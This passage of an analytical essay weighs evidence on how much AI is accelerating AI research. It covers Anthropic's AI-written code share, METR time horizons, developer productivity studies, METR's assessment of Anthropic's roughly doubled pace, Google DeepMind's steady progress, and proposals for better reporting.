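They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold the loop back. They calculate that at ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double every two weeks, but the generation time could be much longer, because training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies could keep improving a model after its main training run, though nobody knows by how much, or shorten the run with more efficient training methods. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't use the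 same gain to train a more capable model.

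## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI already does some of the research on its successors, so people can now measure parts of the loop instead of inferring its strength from past trends. The loop has four steps: AI does more of the work, the work gets done faster, research advances faster, and the result is better AI. A large gain at one step can produce only a small gain at the next.

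### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published some of the most specific figures, which Chan and colleagues collect. AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI says it uses AI in "practically all parts of the company". Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or research ideas, though to varying degrees.

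Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* explains why the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of productivity. AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort, which raises its share of the code without adding much to what they achieve. The share also depends on whether the company counts scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

Anthropic's 26 percent is closer to f, the share of research work that the loop supplies. If f is 0.26 and the returns to research effort are between 1.2 and 1.9, the loop gain is between about 0.3 and 0.5. The gain would pass 1 when AI did between 53 and 83 percent of the work. These estimates are rough, because they leave out the work that people do with AI's help and because companies probably give AI the easiest work first.

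We can't tell from two figures five months apart when AI will reach such a share. If it keeps gaining 25 percentage points every five months, AI will do all the work by late 2027. Benjamin Todd similarly forecasts nearly full automation by the end of that year, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 90 percent in January 2027. But if AI has already taken over most of the work that suits it, its share could level off well below 50 percent.

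### What the models can do

Companies can only hand over work that their models can do. METR tracks this ability with time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete by the hours a skilled person would need for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or roughly threefold growth a year.

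The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. At the current rate, they would reach 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, in 15 months. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and the figure comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving at work that is hard to score.

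AI showed much better judgement in a different test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) consists of eight open-ended AI research tasks in which the model designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results. A fixed coding agent runs the experiments, which separates the choice of experiment from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts on each task. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

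If computing power for experiments limits AI research, this kind of skill would ease that limit. A company whose models had the same advantage in its own research would learn 2.3 times as much from the same computers. But eight tasks are a small sample, and recruited experts may choose experiments less well than researchers who have spent a year on a problem. The tasks also came with a goal, whereas in METR's test the models had to work out for themselves what was worth measuring, which may be why they did so badly.

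BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Anthropic tested its models' judgement by showing them its own researchers' sessions up to the point where the researcher took a wrong turn. Claude Mythos Preview picked a better next step 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a model from five months earlier. Because the test included only sessions in which the researcher went wrong, it doesn't measure how often the model would have gone wrong where the researcher was right.

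### Whether people get more done

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and AI made them slower. METR later updated the result with newer tools (METR, 2026) and surveyed people about their use of AI at work (METR, 2026).

| Evidence | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Experiment, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer (range 2% to 39% longer) |
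| Later experiment, returning developers | Tasks took 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Later experiment, new developers | Tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Survey, 2026 | Typical respondent reported working 3 times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value |

The early result is now mainly of historical interest. Both later ranges are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by late 2025. The true effect could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment may be the ones that benefit most from AI.

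The survey, by contrast, probably overestimates AI's effect. Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time when developers in METR's experiment were working more slowly with it. The respondents were different people answering a different question, but METR's experiment also showed that developers' own estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable.

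Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* points out that the company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement". How much research the extra code makes possible depends on how much of a researcher's work is coding. If coding took half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, coding eight times as fast would raise total output about 1.8-fold. If coding took a quarter, output would rise only 1.3-fold. METR (2026) adds that some of the code behind the eightfold figure may contribute nothing to research, for example because programming with AI is fun.

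### From code to finished software

Two studies of ordinary programmers tracked what happened to the extra code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise, so the extra changes weren't obviously worse. But developers who have to meet a target can also split the same work into smaller changes, and somebody has to review twice as many of them.

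*AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Up to 2.8 times as much coding thus produced 1.3 times as many releases. If the same relation between coding and releases held at Anthropic, eight times as much code would produce about 1.7 times as much finished work.

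AI research might lose less of the gain from faster coding, because a program that speeds up training is useful to the company that wrote it even if nobody else downloads it. It might also lose more, because researchers have to test their ideas, and writing the code for an experiment faster doesn't make the experiment run faster.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed evidence on the last two links comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

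The main public evidence of a speedup is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The result also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz notes that with released models alone, someone could argue there was a single jump and otherwise no change in pace.

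METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the present acceleration. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

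Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. In August, the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

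### What could explain the doubling

If AI caused the doubling by making researchers more productive, it must have made them far more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to the increase in productivity. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

A model's capability depends on its software and on the computing power used to train it. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If the contribution from computing power continues at its old pace, software progress has to triple for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is unchanged, researchers have to get four to nine times as much done. Several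 months of faster progress have also used up some of the easier ideas, so she estimates that researchers now have to get perhaps ten times as much done. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

A tenfold increase is far more than the studies of programmers found, though those studies used older or different tools. The required increase is much smaller if researchers also got more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for its researchers when they become more productive. He uses a formula in which software progress rises with research labour to the power 0.55 and with computing power for research to the power 0.45. By this formula, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if computing power is unchanged,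 but only three times as much if computing power also triples. After accounting for the growth in computing power, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't answer Tadepalli's argument, which is about the computers that run experiments. Those extra computers are part of a slower feedback loop through the economy if the money for them came from selling better AI, but they are an outside input if investors would have paid for them anyway.

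The doubling might also have come from a new training method. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still updated) points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems step by step. Few people thought that AI agents were good enough to be the cause then. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so it may simply have benefited from the same method later.

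METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI has found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and use them for training. That pattern fits nostalgebraist's explanation, but it would also appear if AI were speeding up research and companies aimed that research at those fields.

The two explanations predict different paths for the index in 2027. A new training method would raise the pace once, producing a steeper straight line. If AI is speeding up its own development more and more, the line should keep getting steeper. So far nostalgebraist sees two roughly straight stretches with one bend between them, though the data are sparse. Mowshowitz expects further acceleration, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent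 it over the next year.

### Google's steady progress

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

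In an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

Both statements could be true. Ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory with no new help would slow down. Suppose Google's progress would have fallen to 70 percent of its old pace, but AI made its research about 1.4 times as fast. The index would rise at the same steady rate as before, even though AI was contributing a great deal. The two statements may also refer to different things. Kavukcuoglu was talking about recent gains, which the steady trend reported in October might not include. A company that releases models twice as often, each with half as large an improvement,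 also makes no more progress in a year.

Growing staff and computing power make it hard to choose between these possibilities. That growth could also have kept Google's progress steady, with AI contributing little. At Anthropic, it could have produced part of the speed-up that people attribute to AI. So neither Google's steady progress nor Anthropic's doubled pace shows whether there is a strengthening loop.

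### Data that would show a loop closing

The most useful figure would be progress per unit of outside input, which compares growth in software efficiency with growth in staff and in computing power for training and experiments. Suppose a company's software becomes three times as efficient in one year and five times as efficient in the next. If its staff and computers grew by the same percentage in both years, AI is a good candidate to explain the difference. If they grew much faster in the second year, that alone may explain it. The strongest evidence would be a pace of progress that kept rising while staff and computers stayed fixed, as in the frozen-inputs test.

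Few companies will freeze their budgets to measure how much AI speeds up their research, but they could run a version of METR's developer experiment on whole research teams. They could randomly assign some teams to use last year's models for a few months while the rest used the newest. The difference in progress would show how much a year of better AI adds to research, although the estimate would be less accurate if teams shared their discoveries.

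It would also help to record the share of work that AI does alone, especially on tasks with no checkable answer, where METR's tests found models weakest. The time between one model and the next one that noticeably improves research would give the loop's generation time. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they split research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, because estimates of the returns to research effort depend on that split.

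Almost all of these data belong to the companies. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover internal use of AI poorly or don't specify what companies should report. Tadepalli adds that there is no agreed measure of research automation and that each developer publishes different statistics. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to what its own risk teams have.

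METR's assessment was an early trial of such access. Anthropic let the evaluators see its estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks, then redacted both from the public version because they could help other developers move faster. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.
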